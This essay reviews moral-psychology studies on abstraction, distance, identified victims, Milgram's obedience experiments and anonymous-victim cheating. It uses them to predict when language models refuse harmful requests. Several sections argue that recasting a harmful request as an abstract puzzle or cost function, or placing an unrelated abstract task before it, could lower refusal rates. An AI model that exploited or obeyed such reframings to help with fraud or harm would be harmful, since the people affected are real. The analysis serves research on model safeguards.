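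Nichols and Knobe thought the most likely explanation was that the murder provokes strong feelings, which distort people's judgment. To test this, they compared two concrete cases in the deterministic universe. 64% said a man who rapes a stranger could be fully responsible, but only 23% said so of a man who cheats on his taxes. In a universe without determinism, the figures were 95% and 89%. So the concrete case that provokes little feeling got answers similar to those for the abstract question.

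Later researchers have disputed the role of feeling. Florian Cova and colleagues gave such cases to patients with a form of dementia that blunts emotion, and the patients still held the wrongdoer responsible. In 2014, Adam Feltz and Cova pooled the available studies and concluded that emotional reactions have little effect on people's beliefs about free will and responsibility. Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray argued instead that many readers misunderstand the abstract description, taking it to mean that people's own wishes and decisions make no difference to what they do. Nobody would be responsible if that were true, but determinism doesn't mean that, and readers are less likely to make this mistake when they read about a man planning a murder.

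The questions differ in more than concreteness. In one, participants decide whether a general condition rules out responsibility, which is a philosophical task, and in the other they judge a murderer. A cost function with an instruction to solve for *n* changes the task in a similar way. The contrast is also about blame rather than wrongness, and people can think an act is terrible but still doubt that anyone could be responsible for it.

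### Dilemmas told from near and far

In a sacrificial dilemma, killing or harming one person would save several others. In *Up Close & Personal*, a 2022 preprint from Northwestern, Brustman and Horton rewrote such dilemmas to seem either nearer and more concrete or further away and more abstract. People found it less acceptable to kill one person to save many after reading the near versions. Kara-Yakoubian's *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (2026) describes a similar finding in the journal *Cognition & Emotion*, that people who feel physically closer to a potential victim are less willing to sacrifice that person for the greater good.

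Both results fit the idea that concrete detail makes harm weigh more. Whether they count against construal level theory depends on which part of a dilemma is the high-level part. The theory predicts that distance makes people less willing to kill if that part is the rule against killing, and more willing if it is the goal of saving lives. Distance made people more willing. Brustman and Horton concluded that their results partially support the theory. But the theory can fit either result depending on how researchers classify the features, so it doesn't predict much unless they fix the classification in advance.

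One study, *Construal level and free will beliefs shape perceptions*, varied the goal separately. Participants judged how responsible a man called Alex was when he did or did not have distal intent, meaning an intention directed at the eventual outcome and not just at the immediate act. People who were far from him gave 5.70 with distal intent and 3.87 without it, while people who were near gave 5.02 and 4.19. The gap was 1.83 for the far group and 0.83 for the near group, but the groups did not differ in overall harshness. The far group gave intent more weight, so its judgments were harsher than the near group's when distal intent was present and milder when it was absent.

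Other work suggests that distance and abstraction favour some moral concerns over others. Undergraduates in *The Influence of Temporal and Spatial Distance on Moral Judgment* gave more relative weight to justice, and less to care, when events were further off in time. Women also judged distant transgressions more severely than near ones, while men did not. Dolan (2014) reports in *Abstract thinking increases focus on harm and fairness* that Jaime Napier and Jamie Luguri found people more likely to see harm and fairness as the core of ethics when they consider the big picture. If so, abstract thinking should make a harmless taboo act look milder, which is what Gong and Medin found for the flag, the dog and the incest. It should also make leaving a drunk friend in danger look worse, but Gong and Medin found the opposite.

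### What would these findings predict for refusals?

If Eyal and colleagues are right that abstraction makes moral principles more prominent, a model that worked like their participants should refuse more often under an abstract framing, as long as it can still recognise the principle at stake. "Help someone defraud pensioners" is abstract but states the wrong, so it should draw more refusals than a long request full of sympathetic circumstances. A request written as a cost function doesn't mention the wrong, so the account predicts little about it.

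Gong and Medin's result predicts fewer refusals after abstract thinking. The pooled effect of g = 0.46 would lower a 90% refusal rate to about 80%, using the rough conversion between d and odds. But their participants all judged the same stories, and only the task beforehand differed. The corresponding test on a model would put an unrelated abstract exercise before an unchanged harmful request. Rewriting the request as a puzzle is a different intervention, so a fall in refusals there would be consistent with their result but would not replicate it.

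Žeželj and Jokić's results imply that moving a request from tomorrow to next year should make little difference to refusals, and that asking for another person's judgment should make them more common. But a model that refuses is judging its own possible action. According to Gong and Medin's summary of experiments by Joris Lammers, distance in time made people harsher on others but more lenient on themselves. If a refusal is more like a judgment of oneself, distance should make refusals less common, even though it makes other people's wrongs look worse.

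The work on responsibility and on dilemmas suggests that models would refuse less often when a request leaves out the wrongdoer's particular act or makes the victim remote. Nichols and Knobe's contrast also suggests that a model could endorse a general rule and still go against it in a particular case. Participants in their experiments were more lenient when the question was abstract. Models could show the opposite pattern, condemning fraud when asked about it in general and then helping with a calculation that amounts to fraud.

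## Do people give more to an identified victim?

Thomas Schelling wrote in 1968 that a particular person's death invokes "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe", and that most of this disappears when the death is statistical. If he was right, readers will feel a good deal less sympathy for Joan Pickett when a report gives only the plant's injury rate. The usual example is Jessica McClure, who was trapped in a well in Texas for 58 hours in 1987, when she was 18 months old. Her family received over $700,000 in donations. Small and Loewenstein estimate that the same money could have saved hundreds of children if it had been spent on preventive health care.

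We can't tell from her case why people gave, because she differed from a statistic in several ways at once. The public knew her face and her parents, and could see that she would die unless somebody got her out. Experiments can, at least in principle, test these differences separately.

### Four explanations tested

Jenni and Loewenstein tested the four differences they had listed: vividness, certainty, the share of the people at risk who can be saved, and whether the decision comes before or after something has gone wrong. For each, they wrote a pair of stories that differed mainly in that respect. In the pair on vividness, a road accident injures either "a person" or a young secretary on her way to spend the weekend with her parents. In the pair on shares, a safety programme saves either all 25 people who die each year at one interchange or 25 of the 50,000 who die each year on American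 roads.

In the first study, 86 people rated the stories one at a time in mixed order. Another 41 saw both stories in each pair together and chose which risk was more important to remove. The table shows how many people favoured the version each explanation predicts and how many favoured the other.

| Version predicted to matter more | Rated separately (for / against) | Compared directly (for / against) |
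|---|---|---|
| Victim described vividly | 8 / 13 | 4 / 1 |
| Deaths certain | 26 / 6 | 11 / 8 |
| Larger share of those at risk saved | 44 / 13 | 21 / 3 |
| Action after the event | 12 / 24 | 7 / 9 |

Everyone else rated the two versions equally important, which was the most common answer for most pairs. Certainty affected only the judgments of people who didn't see the two versions side by side, so they may not endorse its influence on reflection. The timing of the decision had the opposite of the expected effect, with more people favouring prevention. Only the share of people saved had the expected effect under both methods.

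The second study, with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport, first checked that the effect existed. Participants imagined being a hospital administrator who rejects an expensive measure with a 0.1% chance of saving a child from lead poisoning, after which a child dies. They felt more responsible when the measure was a treatment for a child already in the hospital than when it was a screening programme for the whole community. Separate tests of vividness, certainty and timing found no reliable effects, even though the vivid stories were now presented as news reports, some with a photograph. Participants gave higher priority to a project that would prevent 2 of 4 deaths at an intersection than to one that would prevent 2 of 1,700 deaths across Pennsylvania, though the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.06). Jenni and Loewenstein wondered whether "percentage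 of reference group saved effect" would be a more accurate name for the whole phenomenon.

The result on shares can be read in other ways. They acknowledge that a programme that ends all deaths at one interchange may sound more effective than one that slightly reduces a national total. The share also depends on how someone describes the group. Joan Pickett is the whole group if the manager thinks about press 4, and one of several hundred if the manager thinks about the plant, but her risk is the same either way.

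### A victim nobody describes

Any information about a victim also gives people a reason to like or dislike that victim. Small and Loewenstein's design avoids this because participants learned nothing about the partner whose number they drew.

In the laboratory study, givers who drew the number before deciding gave an average of $3.42 of their $10, and those who drew it afterwards gave $2.12. The difference is about d = 0.59, calculated from the published means and standard deviations. Drawing the number first made gifts larger but did not lead many more people to give. About 15% of the first group and 19% of the second kept everything, while 46% of the first group and 19% of the second gave at least half.

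The field study used a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes for families in need. Researchers paid 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh $5 for an unrelated survey and then handed them the letter, which briefly described four families on a waiting list. In one version the charity had already chosen the family that would get the next house, and in the other it would choose later. Neither version revealed which family. People gave an average of $2.93 when the family had already been chosen and $2.33 when it had not (d = 0.26), and 70% gave something in the first case compared with 57% in the second.

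A charity that has already made its choice may seem better organised, which could explain the field result but not the laboratory result, since the laboratory study involved no charity. Together, the two studies are the cleanest evidence that identification matters in itself, but the evidence is not strong, with p values of 0.02 in the laboratory and 0.05 in the field. Even if each effect is as large as it appeared, a repeat of the laboratory study with the same number of people would reach significance only about 63% of the time, and a repeat of the field study about half the time. Small and Loewenstein also assigned whole sessions of students to one version or the other but analysed the students as if each had been assigned separately. That overstates the certainty of the result if sessions differed for other reasons.

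### Does thinking about it help?

If people give more to identified victims than to statistical ones, pointing this out might lead them to give more to statistical victims or less to identified ones. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, predicted that people would give less to identified victims. They argued that sympathy for an identified person comes quickly and that deliberate thought can suppress it. Statistical victims arouse little sympathy to begin with, so deliberation has little to suppress, and it doesn't add any.

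All four of their studies took place around a university in Pennsylvania and used real money. Each participant earned five one-dollar bills for completing a survey about technology, then received a letter from the charity Save the Children about hunger in Africa. They could donate any of the money by returning it in a sealed envelope. One version of the letter had a photograph and short description of a little girl. The other gave facts, including that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children.

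| Study | People | Condition | Gift to the girl | Gift to statistical victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | no lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| 1 | 121 | lesson about the effect | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| 3 | 159 | letter only | $2.38 | $1.14 |
| 3 | 159 | girl and statistics together | $1.43 | |
| 4 | 165 | questions about feelings first | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| 4 | 165 | calculations first | $1.19 | $1.54 |

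In study 1, half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics, with Jessica McClure as the example. The lesson made gifts to the girl and to the statistical victims similar, but only by halving gifts to the girl. Participants also rated how upset, touched and sympathetic they felt. The girl did not produce reliably stronger feelings than the statistics (p = 0.18), which is a problem for an explanation based on sympathy. Feelings were more closely correlated with donations among people who saw the girl without the lesson (0.55) than in the other groups (0.33 to 0.39).

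The lesson's claim that "people give more to identifiable victims" could sound like a criticism of giving to them, so Study 2 varied the wording. All 99 participants read the lesson, but for half of them it said that people react less to statistics. The wording made no reliable difference, and average gifts in all four groups were between $1.00 and $1.43. Because every participant read a lesson, this study alone couldn't show that lessons reduce giving.

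Study 3 used the statistics themselves instead of a lesson. People who saw the girl together with the statistics gave $1.43, much less than people who saw only the girl and not reliably more than people who saw only the statistics. Small and colleagues suggest that the statistics made donors think of all the children their money would not reach.

### Arithmetic before giving

In study 4, half the participants answered five arithmetic questions, such as how far an object moving at five feet per minute travels in 360 seconds. The other half reported their feelings about words such as "baby". Neither group learned anything about victims or bias before reading the usual letter. Participants who had done arithmetic gave the girl about half as much as those who had reported feelings, but the two groups gave nearly the same amount to statistical victims.

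This experiment comes closest to a puzzle framing of all the experiments on helping. The arithmetic was unrelated to the girl's needs, yet it seems to have weakened people's response to her, roughly as we would expect if solving a problem crowds out concern for people.

The study had no group that did neither task, so the arithmetic may have lowered gifts or the questions about feelings may have raised them. The other studies suggest that the arithmetic lowered them, since people who saw only the girl gave her $2.83 in study 1 and $2.38 in study 3, and the feelings group gave a similar $2.34. But this compares different samples. Besides putting people in an emotional frame of mind, asking what they feel when they hear "baby" could make them think fondly of small children just before they see a picture of one.

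The estimates are also imprecise. The difference between the two groups who saw the girl is about d = 0.63, with an interval from roughly 0.2 to 1.1. The published F value for this difference (3.49) is repeated from another test. The F value calculated from the means is about 8, which agrees with the reported p value and effect size, so the misprint probably doesn't affect the conclusion. The key claim, that calculation affected gifts to the girl but not gifts to statistical victims, depends on an interaction with p of about 0.03.

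Even if the result is sound, the exercise differs from a puzzle framing in the same way as Gong and Medin's how-or-why task, because participants finished it before they met the case. They had the girl's picture and story in front of them when they decided. If unrelated sums came before a harmful request that described its victim, and a model's refusals fell as much as gifts did, a refusal rate of 90% would drop to about 74%, using the same rough conversion as before. The study predicts no change for a request that mentions victims only as a number.

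### One child or eight

Small and colleagues compared one girl with millions of children, so their letters varied the number of victims along with the information about them. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, varied the two separately. They told 247 students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem about either one sick child or eight, who would die unless somebody raised 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) for a drug. The treatment would go to all of the children or to none, so the share saved was the same. The table shows how much the students said they would give, on average, in shekels.

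| Information given | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and picture | 84 | 43 |

Identifying information raised the amount for one child but had no reliable effect for eight children. The figures are noisy, though. The amount was lower for a child known only by age than for one the students knew nothing about, and the standard deviation in one group was 123 shekels.

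Their second study, with 112 students, found the same pattern. The students offered 53 shekels to a fully identified child and 36 to an unidentified one, but 30 to an identified group and 45 to an unidentified group. They rated their distress at 5.3 out of 7 for the fully identified child and between 4.0 and 4.4 in every other condition. Kogut and Ritov propose that people see one individual as a coherent whole and process information about that person more fully than information about a group.

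In the third study, 78 students could donate from the ten shekels they had just earned, or add money of their own. They gave an average of 6.37 shekels to one identified child and 3.22 to eight identified children. This is a large difference in real money (d ≈ 0.70), but it concerns the number of victims. Because every child was identified, the study does not test whether identifying one child increases donations.

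Compassion fade is the tendency to give less as the number of victims grows. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found that people help less when the group of victims is larger. This is separate from the identifiable-victim effect, but comparing responses to a photograph of one child with responses to a figure in the millions tests both at once.

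### The average effect

In 2016, Lee and Feeley pooled 41 comparisons between identified and unidentified victims from 13 articles. The average effect was r = 0.05 (about d = 0.10), and the 95% interval, 0.003 to 0.10 on the r scale, barely excluded zero. The average was r = 0.10 (about d = 0.20) when the identified victim was a single person and r = −0.09 when researchers identified a group, so identifying a group may have reduced help.

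The average effect was also larger when the unidentified victim was one person (r = 0.13) than when it was a group (r = 0.01), though the difference narrowly missed significance. This is surprising, because Schelling had in mind the contrast between one known child and many unknown people. Part of the reason is that the second set includes comparisons between identified and unidentified groups, where identification tends not to increase giving. Still, the pooled evidence gives little support to the idea that people give much more to an identified victim than to statistical ones.

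Lee and Feeley excluded Small and Loewenstein's studies from the average because, in their view, the recipients were not victims of serious harm. The 0.05 average is therefore not direct evidence about victims who have already been chosen but not described.

Lee and Feeley found little sign that journals had favoured positive results. Maier, Wong and Feldman later reanalysed the same comparisons and found moderate evidence of such bias. After correcting for it, they estimated an effect of r = 0.002, and the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. That figure comes from averaging over several statistical models, so Replication Index's objection to the method may apply here too. But the three studies with the most statistical power in Lee and Feeley's set found effects of almost zero without any correction. One of them had 12,802 participants and an effect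 of r = 0.004.

### Two failed replications

Maier, Wong and Feldman also ran a new experiment based on the Save the Children studies. FORRT's online atlas of replication attempts lists it as a failed replication in the entry *Sympathy and callousness*. The experiment measured effects with partial eta squared, the share of the variation in donations that a factor explains once the other factors in the design are set aside. For identification it was 0.000, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.003, compared with 0.06 in study 1 of the original paper. Converted roughly to Cohen's d, the original effect was about 0.5 and the top of the replication's interval is about 0.11, just above Lee and Feeley's average of 0.10.

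When people give no more to an identified victim, there is no difference for a lesson or arithmetic problems to remove. FORRT lists no other replication of the paper, so the finding about arithmetic may still depend on only the original 165 participants.

The second failed replication is of Kogut and Ritov's work. Majumder and colleagues (2024) repeated their second study with 2,003 Americans recruited online, of whom 1,835 remained after exclusions planned in advance. Participants read about one or eight sick children, with or without names, ages and pictures, and chose how much of an imaginary $5 to donate. In the original study, the interaction between the number of children and whether they were identified explained about 6% of the variation. The new sample was large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting an interaction that explained less than 1%, but there was no sign of one. There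 was no such pattern in distress or sympathy either. FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* also records this replication as failed.

Majumder and colleagues added conditions in which the children were explicitly American or Russian. People offered less for the Russian children than for the American ones (d = −0.24) or for children they had no details about (d = −0.19). Identifying a victim can therefore reduce help if the details mark the victim as an outsider. This supports Small and Loewenstein's reason for withholding every detail, which was that donors learn something about a person from a name, in addition to the name making the person definite.

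### Hypothetical money and other replies

Defenders of the effect can point out that participants in Majumder and colleagues' experiment gave away hypothetical money. Since this costs them nothing, people may offer a lot regardless of who is in need. Lee and Feeley's figures give this some support. Of the outcomes they compared, only actual donations showed a reliable effect, at r = 0.08, or about d = 0.16. But Kogut and Ritov's first two studies also used hypothetical money and found a clear effect, so this objection doesn't explain why the same kind of study later failed to find one. It is a better defense of Kogut and Ritov's third study and the original Save the Children experiments, which used real money.

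The replication's $5 limit could also have hidden a small effect. Kogut and Ritov let people name any amount, whereas in the replication the average answer was about $3 and many people chose the maximum, which left less room for a difference to appear. But the same scale did detect the lower offers for Russian children. The replication also used slightly distorted versions of the original photographs, which is a drawback in a study of whether seeing a face matters.

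The participants also differed, and Israeli students in about 2005 may have reacted to children from their own country in a way that American online workers did not in 2019. Majumder and colleagues reply that an effect found only with particular people or photographs would have little theoretical or practical importance. That is a fair answer to anyone who treats the identifiable-victim effect as a general feature of human judgment, as charities and psychologists often have. A narrower effect could still exist, and a large preregistered experiment with real payments would be a good way to look for it.

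### What survives

We can no longer reasonably expect a name and a photograph to double donations, as they did in the first Save the Children study. If the true average effect is d = 0.10 and the standard deviation of donations is about $2, as it was in that study, identifying a victim adds around 20 cents to what a person gives out of $5. The effect could be larger when people see a single photographed child and give real money, or it could be zero.

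Neither replication tested a victim who had already been chosen but not described, so the replications don't count against Small and Loewenstein's result, though its samples were modest and its p values borderline. They also don't count against Jenni and Loewenstein's result about shares, which doesn't depend on faces or names. People who compared the two road programmes directly still preferred to save 25 of 25, which suggests that they consider the proportion a good reason for their choice and would defend it if asked.

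At the plant, then, adding Joan Pickett's name to a report on injury rates might change a manager's reaction very little, while describing her as the only person at risk on press 4 might change it more. Neither comparison covers the cost function, which describes the situation without mentioning victims. Experiments on donations can't easily include a description like that, because an appeal for money has to be for somebody. Experiments on cheating and harm can, because people can hurt others without ever learning that they exist.

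## Do people do more harm when the victim is unseen, unnamed or missing?

Refusing a request means declining to take part in harm, so experiments in which people can hurt or cheat somebody are closer to refusal than experiments on donations. A person who is indifferent to the victim can fail a charity by doing nothing, but can do harm only by going ahead with an action.

In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), the psychologist Stanley Milgram asks when people told to act with increasing severity against someone else will comply and when they will refuse.

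### Milgram's proximity series

Between August 1961 and May 1962, Milgram ran 23 versions of one experiment, nearly all at Yale. Each participant played a "teacher" who tested a "learner" on pairs of words. Whenever the learner made a mistake, the teacher had to give a stronger electric shock, up to 450 volts, and an experimenter urged hesitant teachers to continue. The shocks were fake, and in almost every version the learner was an actor.

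Milgram varied how close the learner was to the participant in four versions of his experiment. The figures below come from *Meta-Milgram*, by Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), who checked them against Milgram's handwritten data sheets.

| Position of the learner | Went to 450 volts | Stopped earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Next room, no cries | 26 of 40 (65%) | 35% |
| Next room, cries audible | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 37.5% |
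| Same room, just behind the teacher | 16 of 40 (40%) | 60% |
| Same room, teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) | 70% |

The refusal rate in the last column doubles from the top row to the bottom. By the rough conversion used for refusals, that is a d of about 0.8, far larger than the effects of distance in time or of an identified victim that remained in large replications.

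Hearing the learner's cries made no difference, but the learner in the first row was not silent. According to Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*, he pounded on the wall at 300 volts and stopped responding after 315. The same textbook table lists a pilot study in which teachers heard nothing from the next room, and all of them continued to the maximum shock. The 100% deserves little weight because a pilot is only a preliminary trial. The pilot is still the closest Milgram came to testing a victim who gives no sign of suffering, though even those teachers knew that somebody was in the next room.

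### Why might closeness matter?

Moving the learner into the room changes several things. The teacher can see the learner in pain, but the learner can also see the teacher, and it may be harder to hurt someone who is watching. In the last version the teacher also has to hold the learner's hand down, which makes it difficult to think of the shocks as coming from the machine.

Hiding the victim may also change what participants believe. Haslam and colleagues note that many participants seem to have doubted the set-up, and that their analysis did not measure those doubts. If doubt was more common when participants could only hear the learner through a wall, some of those who went to 450 volts thought they were hurting nobody. They would then resemble the consultant who receives the plant's cost function without knowing what it represents, and their obedience would be little evidence of how much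 they cared.

Milgram also ran the versions one after another, and Macmillan's textbook chapter *Obedience to Authority* notes that he didn't assign participants to them at random. Two other versions differed only in the actors who played the learner and the experimenter, yet 26 of 40 teachers went to the end in one and 20 of 40 in the other. That 15-point gap is within the range of chance, but it is not much smaller than the 22.5-point gap between the learner who cried out next door and the learner in the same room. Combining the four versions that varied distance into two pairs gives stronger evidence that closeness mattered. About 64% of teachers obeyed when the learner was next door and 35% when he was in the room, a difference of 29 points with a 95% interval from about 14 to 44. Closeness probably reduced obedience, though we can't be sure by how much.

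The Polish psychologist Tomasz Grzyb has made similar criticisms, adding that only men took part in these versions. Medical Xpress (2024) describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues varied the layout of the room within a single study, and reports that people obeyed more when the authority was near. This finding concerns distance from the person giving the orders, which Milgram's results also suggest is important.

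### Doing only part of the harm

Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 of the 23 versions, leaving out two in which going to 450 volts meant disobeying the experimenter. Of the 740 participants in the pooled versions, 43.6% went to 450 volts. The researchers coded each version for 14 features and used logistic regression to estimate how each feature changed the odds of going that far when the others stayed the same.

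Eight features affected obedience, including how close the learner was. The features describing the relation between teacher and learner explained about as much of the variation as those describing the experimenter. Obedience varied widely, as the results from five versions show.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Participant reads out the words, another "teacher" gives the shocks | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
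| Baseline, with the learner crying out next door | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Experimenter leaves, but the teacher has his phone number | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Learner is the teacher's friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Teacher chooses the level of shock | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

In the last row, nobody asked the teachers to increase the shocks, and all but one stayed below the maximum, although the learner was still out of sight. This makes it hard to believe that teachers wanted to hurt the learner or did not mind doing so. Not seeing the victim made it easier to go along with an order, but it did not give people a reason to do harm.

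A friend or relative is the opposite of an anonymous victim. According to *Stanley Milgram's Obedience to Authority "Relationship" Condition*, the participant and a friend or relative drew lots for their roles, and the teacher watched the experimenter put the other in the electric chair. Only three teachers then went to the end. A much weaker connection may also reduce obedience. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) expected participants to obey less if they had first taught the learner the material instead of only testing him on it. When participants only tested him, 36 of 40 pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts. The results partly confirmed this expectation, although the effort of teaching someone could make a participant more reluctant to punish his mistakes even without a closer bond.

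The first row of the table is the most relevant to puzzle framings. The learner was as far away as in the baseline version and cried out in the same way, but the participant now only read out the words. In the regression, the odds of carrying on were about nine times higher in this version. A language model given a calculation from a harmful plan is in a similar position, because it does an intellectual task while somebody else does the harm. A puzzle framing could therefore reduce refusals because the model plays a smaller part, even if the description still showed the victim clearly.

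The evidence for that estimate is weak because it all comes from one version with 40 participants. Two actors playing fellow "teachers" were also in the room, so participants had company as well as a smaller role. Other experiments suggest that the role itself matters, at least when people judge what somebody does. Ziano and colleagues (2021) illustrate the difference with a child, Ann, who can harm another child, Bob, directly by pushing him off a swing or indirectly by sawing through the branch that holds it up. In earlier experiments, Royzman and Baron found that people preferred indirect harm to direct harm and considered it more moral, even when the victim was hurt equally.

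Milgram explained obedience as an "agentic state", in which people see themselves as instruments of an authority and no longer feel responsible for what they do. This would account for the participants who willingly read out the words, but it doesn't explain why the learner's position would matter. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* calls the explanation increasingly unconvincing, and *Shock Treatment* finds the most compelling case against it in Milgram's own results. Haslam and colleagues take no side on what obedience is, but they conclude that any account based only on the experimenter's influence, or only on the teacher's disengagement from the learner, must be incomplete.

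### What people expect and what they do

Most of the experiments on distance and moral judgment asked people to read a story and rate it. Milgram doubted that such exercises could reveal much about obedience. He wrote that all musing is "mere speculation" until somebody has to obey or defy an order in a real case.

A comparison from Milgram's own project supports him. He described the baseline experiment to psychiatrists and other people and asked them to estimate how many participants would obey. The psychiatrists expected about one person in 800 to go to the end. The actual rate was 62.5%, about 500 times their estimate. The description they read included the victim, the voltage and the cries, but it did not convey how strongly the situation would push a participant to obey.

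The comparison is between one group's predictions and another group's behaviour. A cleaner test would randomly assign people either to predict their own behaviour or to face the real situation. Still, the psychiatrists' error is so large that it's risky to infer how someone would act from their rating of a story. They had far more detail than a reader of "people sometimes obey harmful orders", so concrete detail on the page does not guarantee a realistic judgment.

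### Victims without names

Milgram's teachers always had a particular learner, but in other experiments the victim was anonymous. The most familiar result from those experiments is best set aside. In *Nameless + harmless = blameless*, Gino, Shu and Bazerman (2010) argued that a rational judge who knows only what the person who acted knew would not let the verdict on an unethical act depend on whether its victim is identifiable or whether it happened to cause harm. They reported five laboratory studies in which both factors affected people's judgments.

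Those studies are no longer reliable evidence. On Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers who published with Francesca Gino report where their data came from, Max Bazerman says that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all five. He says he never had access to the raw data and lacks what he would need to reproduce the results. In February 2025 he wrote that a replication he took part in had not confirmed the original finding, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He doesn't allege in his statement that the data were false.

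The second study found that chance outcomes changed how ethical a decision seemed, especially when the victim was identified. In *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, the main preregistered analysis did not reaffirm this. FORRT's *Nameless+harmless=blameless* lists no other replication of the paper, so the other four studies have been neither confirmed nor refuted. Because no data are available to check them, they give no usable support to the idea that people excuse wrongs against nameless victims.

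The better evidence on anonymity comes from experiments in which people decide whether to do wrong themselves. Kai Chi Yam and Scott Reynolds report three in *The Effects of Victim Anonymity on Unethical Behavior* (2016). Participants withheld more life-saving products from anonymous victims than from identifiable ones, divided a payment less fairly with an anonymous partner, and cheated an anonymous person more. In all three experiments, the guilt participants expected to feel could statistically explain the difference.

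Guilt is a plausible explanation, but that analysis can't establish it. Yam and Reynolds varied whether the victim was anonymous, not how guilty participants expected to feel. People who have already decided to cheat may play down that guilt, which would produce much the same statistics.

Ethical Systems' *Why It's Important to Know Who the Victims of Corruption Are* traces the underlying idea to Benjamin Franklin, who thought that good people fall into defrauding the government more easily than into any other dishonesty. Defrauding a government is a more extreme case than cheating an anonymous partner, because the loss is spread across millions of taxpayers, none of whom will notice it.

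### Cheating four people at once

*Careful Cheating* (Amir, Kogut and Bereby-Meyer, 2016) tested whether people cheat a group more readily than one person. Israeli students predicted the outcomes of 20 coin tosses, tossed the coin themselves and reported how many predictions had been right. Each correct prediction they reported earned them 2 shekels (about 50 cents) and took money from an opponent's account, although only one participant in ten was paid. Nobody could check the tosses. Honest reports would average about 10, so a higher average reveals cheating without showing who cheated.

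Participants faced either one opponent or a group of four. In studies 1 and 3, some participants facing a group learned only how much the group would lose in total. In studies 2 and 3, others also learned how much each member would lose. The table shows the average number of correct predictions that participants reported.

| Study | People | One opponent | Group, total loss only | Group, loss per person stated |
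|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 10.82 | 11.49 | |
| 2 | 152 | 12.32 | | 12.11 |
| 3 | 109 | 10.62 | 11.57 | 10.84 |

Amir and colleagues conclude that people cheat a group more than a single opponent only when they aren't told what each member loses. When four people share a loss of 8 shekels, each loses 2, the same as the single opponent. Participants seem to have responded to the harm stated in the instructions, not the harm they could have worked out by dividing by four. The injuries in the plant manager's problem are similarly hidden in the constant *b*, though they are much harder to work out.

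The evidence for this is weak. Simple comparisons of the two averages give p values of about 0.09 in study 1 and 0.14 in study 3. The published p values, 0.028 and 0.047, come from regressions that also included participants' thinking-style scores and the interactions between those scores and opponent type. In such a model, the coefficient for opponent type may describe only a hypothetical person who scores zero on the scales. That seems to have happened in study 1, where the coefficient is larger than the range of the outcome. Pooling the two simple comparisons gives d of about 0.3, with an interval from roughly 0.04 to 0.57.

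The claim that stating the loss per person removes the difference has weaker support. The only direct test is in study 3, where the difference between 11.57 and 10.84 could easily be chance. Comparing study 1 with study 2 doesn't help, because participants facing a single opponent received the same instructions in both, yet reported 10.82 correct predictions in one and 12.32 in the other. That difference between samples is more than twice the effect of facing a group in study 1.

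Study 2 also varied how much the victims lost. Participants who cost each opponent half a shekel reported 12.69 correct predictions, and those who cost each opponent 2 shekels reported 11.70 (p = 0.056). In study 1, the size of the loss made no difference. If stating the loss makes people more careful, it probably does so only when the loss is large enough to matter to them.

### Does calculating make people cheat more?

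If calculation shifts people's attention from victims to quantities, people in a calculating frame of mind should cheat more. People gave the girl less after doing arithmetic, which is consistent with this, but that finding comes from one small experiment on helping, not cheating.

Amir and colleagues' studies of cheating offer some support. In studies 1 and 3, participants filled in a questionnaire on whether they tend to think analytically or intuitively. In study 1, the more analytical students reported more correct predictions against a group, and this link was weaker against one person. In study 3, the link appeared only against the group whose loss was stated as a total, and the more analytical students reported fewer correct predictions against a single opponent. Intuitive thinking seemed to restrain cheating against one person in study 1, but not in study 3.

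These are correlations with how people describe their usual way of thinking. Students who enjoy analysis may differ from other students in many ways, such as how readily they notice that nobody can check the coin. Testing whether thinking style has a causal effect requires an experiment that changes how people think, usually by pushing them toward intuition, for example by making them answer quickly.

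Pooled results from experiments of that kind point in the opposite direction when the victim is abstract, such as a research budget. Encouraging intuition raised the odds of lying by about 46%, enough to take the share of people lying from 40% to about 49%, and the average lie grew by g = 0.26. When the lie hurt a concrete person, encouraging intuition had no reliable effect. One possible explanation is that intuition favours both benefiting oneself and sparing other people, and that the second tendency cancels the first only when the lie would hurt a concrete person.

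Many more experiments used one kind of victim than the other, and their results varied widely. Finding a reliable effect for abstract victims but not for concrete ones also doesn't show that the two effects differ. Even so, these results make it hard to claim that careful thought in general makes people callous. Deliberating about whether to lie includes thinking about the lie, whereas someone solving for *n* may be thinking hard about something else.

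All three experiments on anonymous victims had positive results, but they come from dishonesty research, where many negative results seem to go unpublished. This makes them weaker evidence than they would otherwise be. *The truth about lies* (2019), a meta-analysis of experiments on dishonesty, found substantial evidence of publication bias in almost every measure. In *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research*, Bartoš analyzed 286 test statistics from 99 articles. The analysis suggested that few of the results would replicate and that many studies were missing from the published record. Of the 61 articles that contributed more than one statistic, 11 had results that looked too good to be true.

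### Do people supply the missing victim?

The psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray's theory of dyadic morality suggests why a victim's absence might affect moral judgment. In their account, people judge acts by comparing them with a two-part template, in which an agent intentionally harms a patient, meaning somebody who can suffer. The more closely an act matches the template, the worse it seems. A company that understates its emissions matches it less well than a man who kicks a child, because it is harder to say who suffers.

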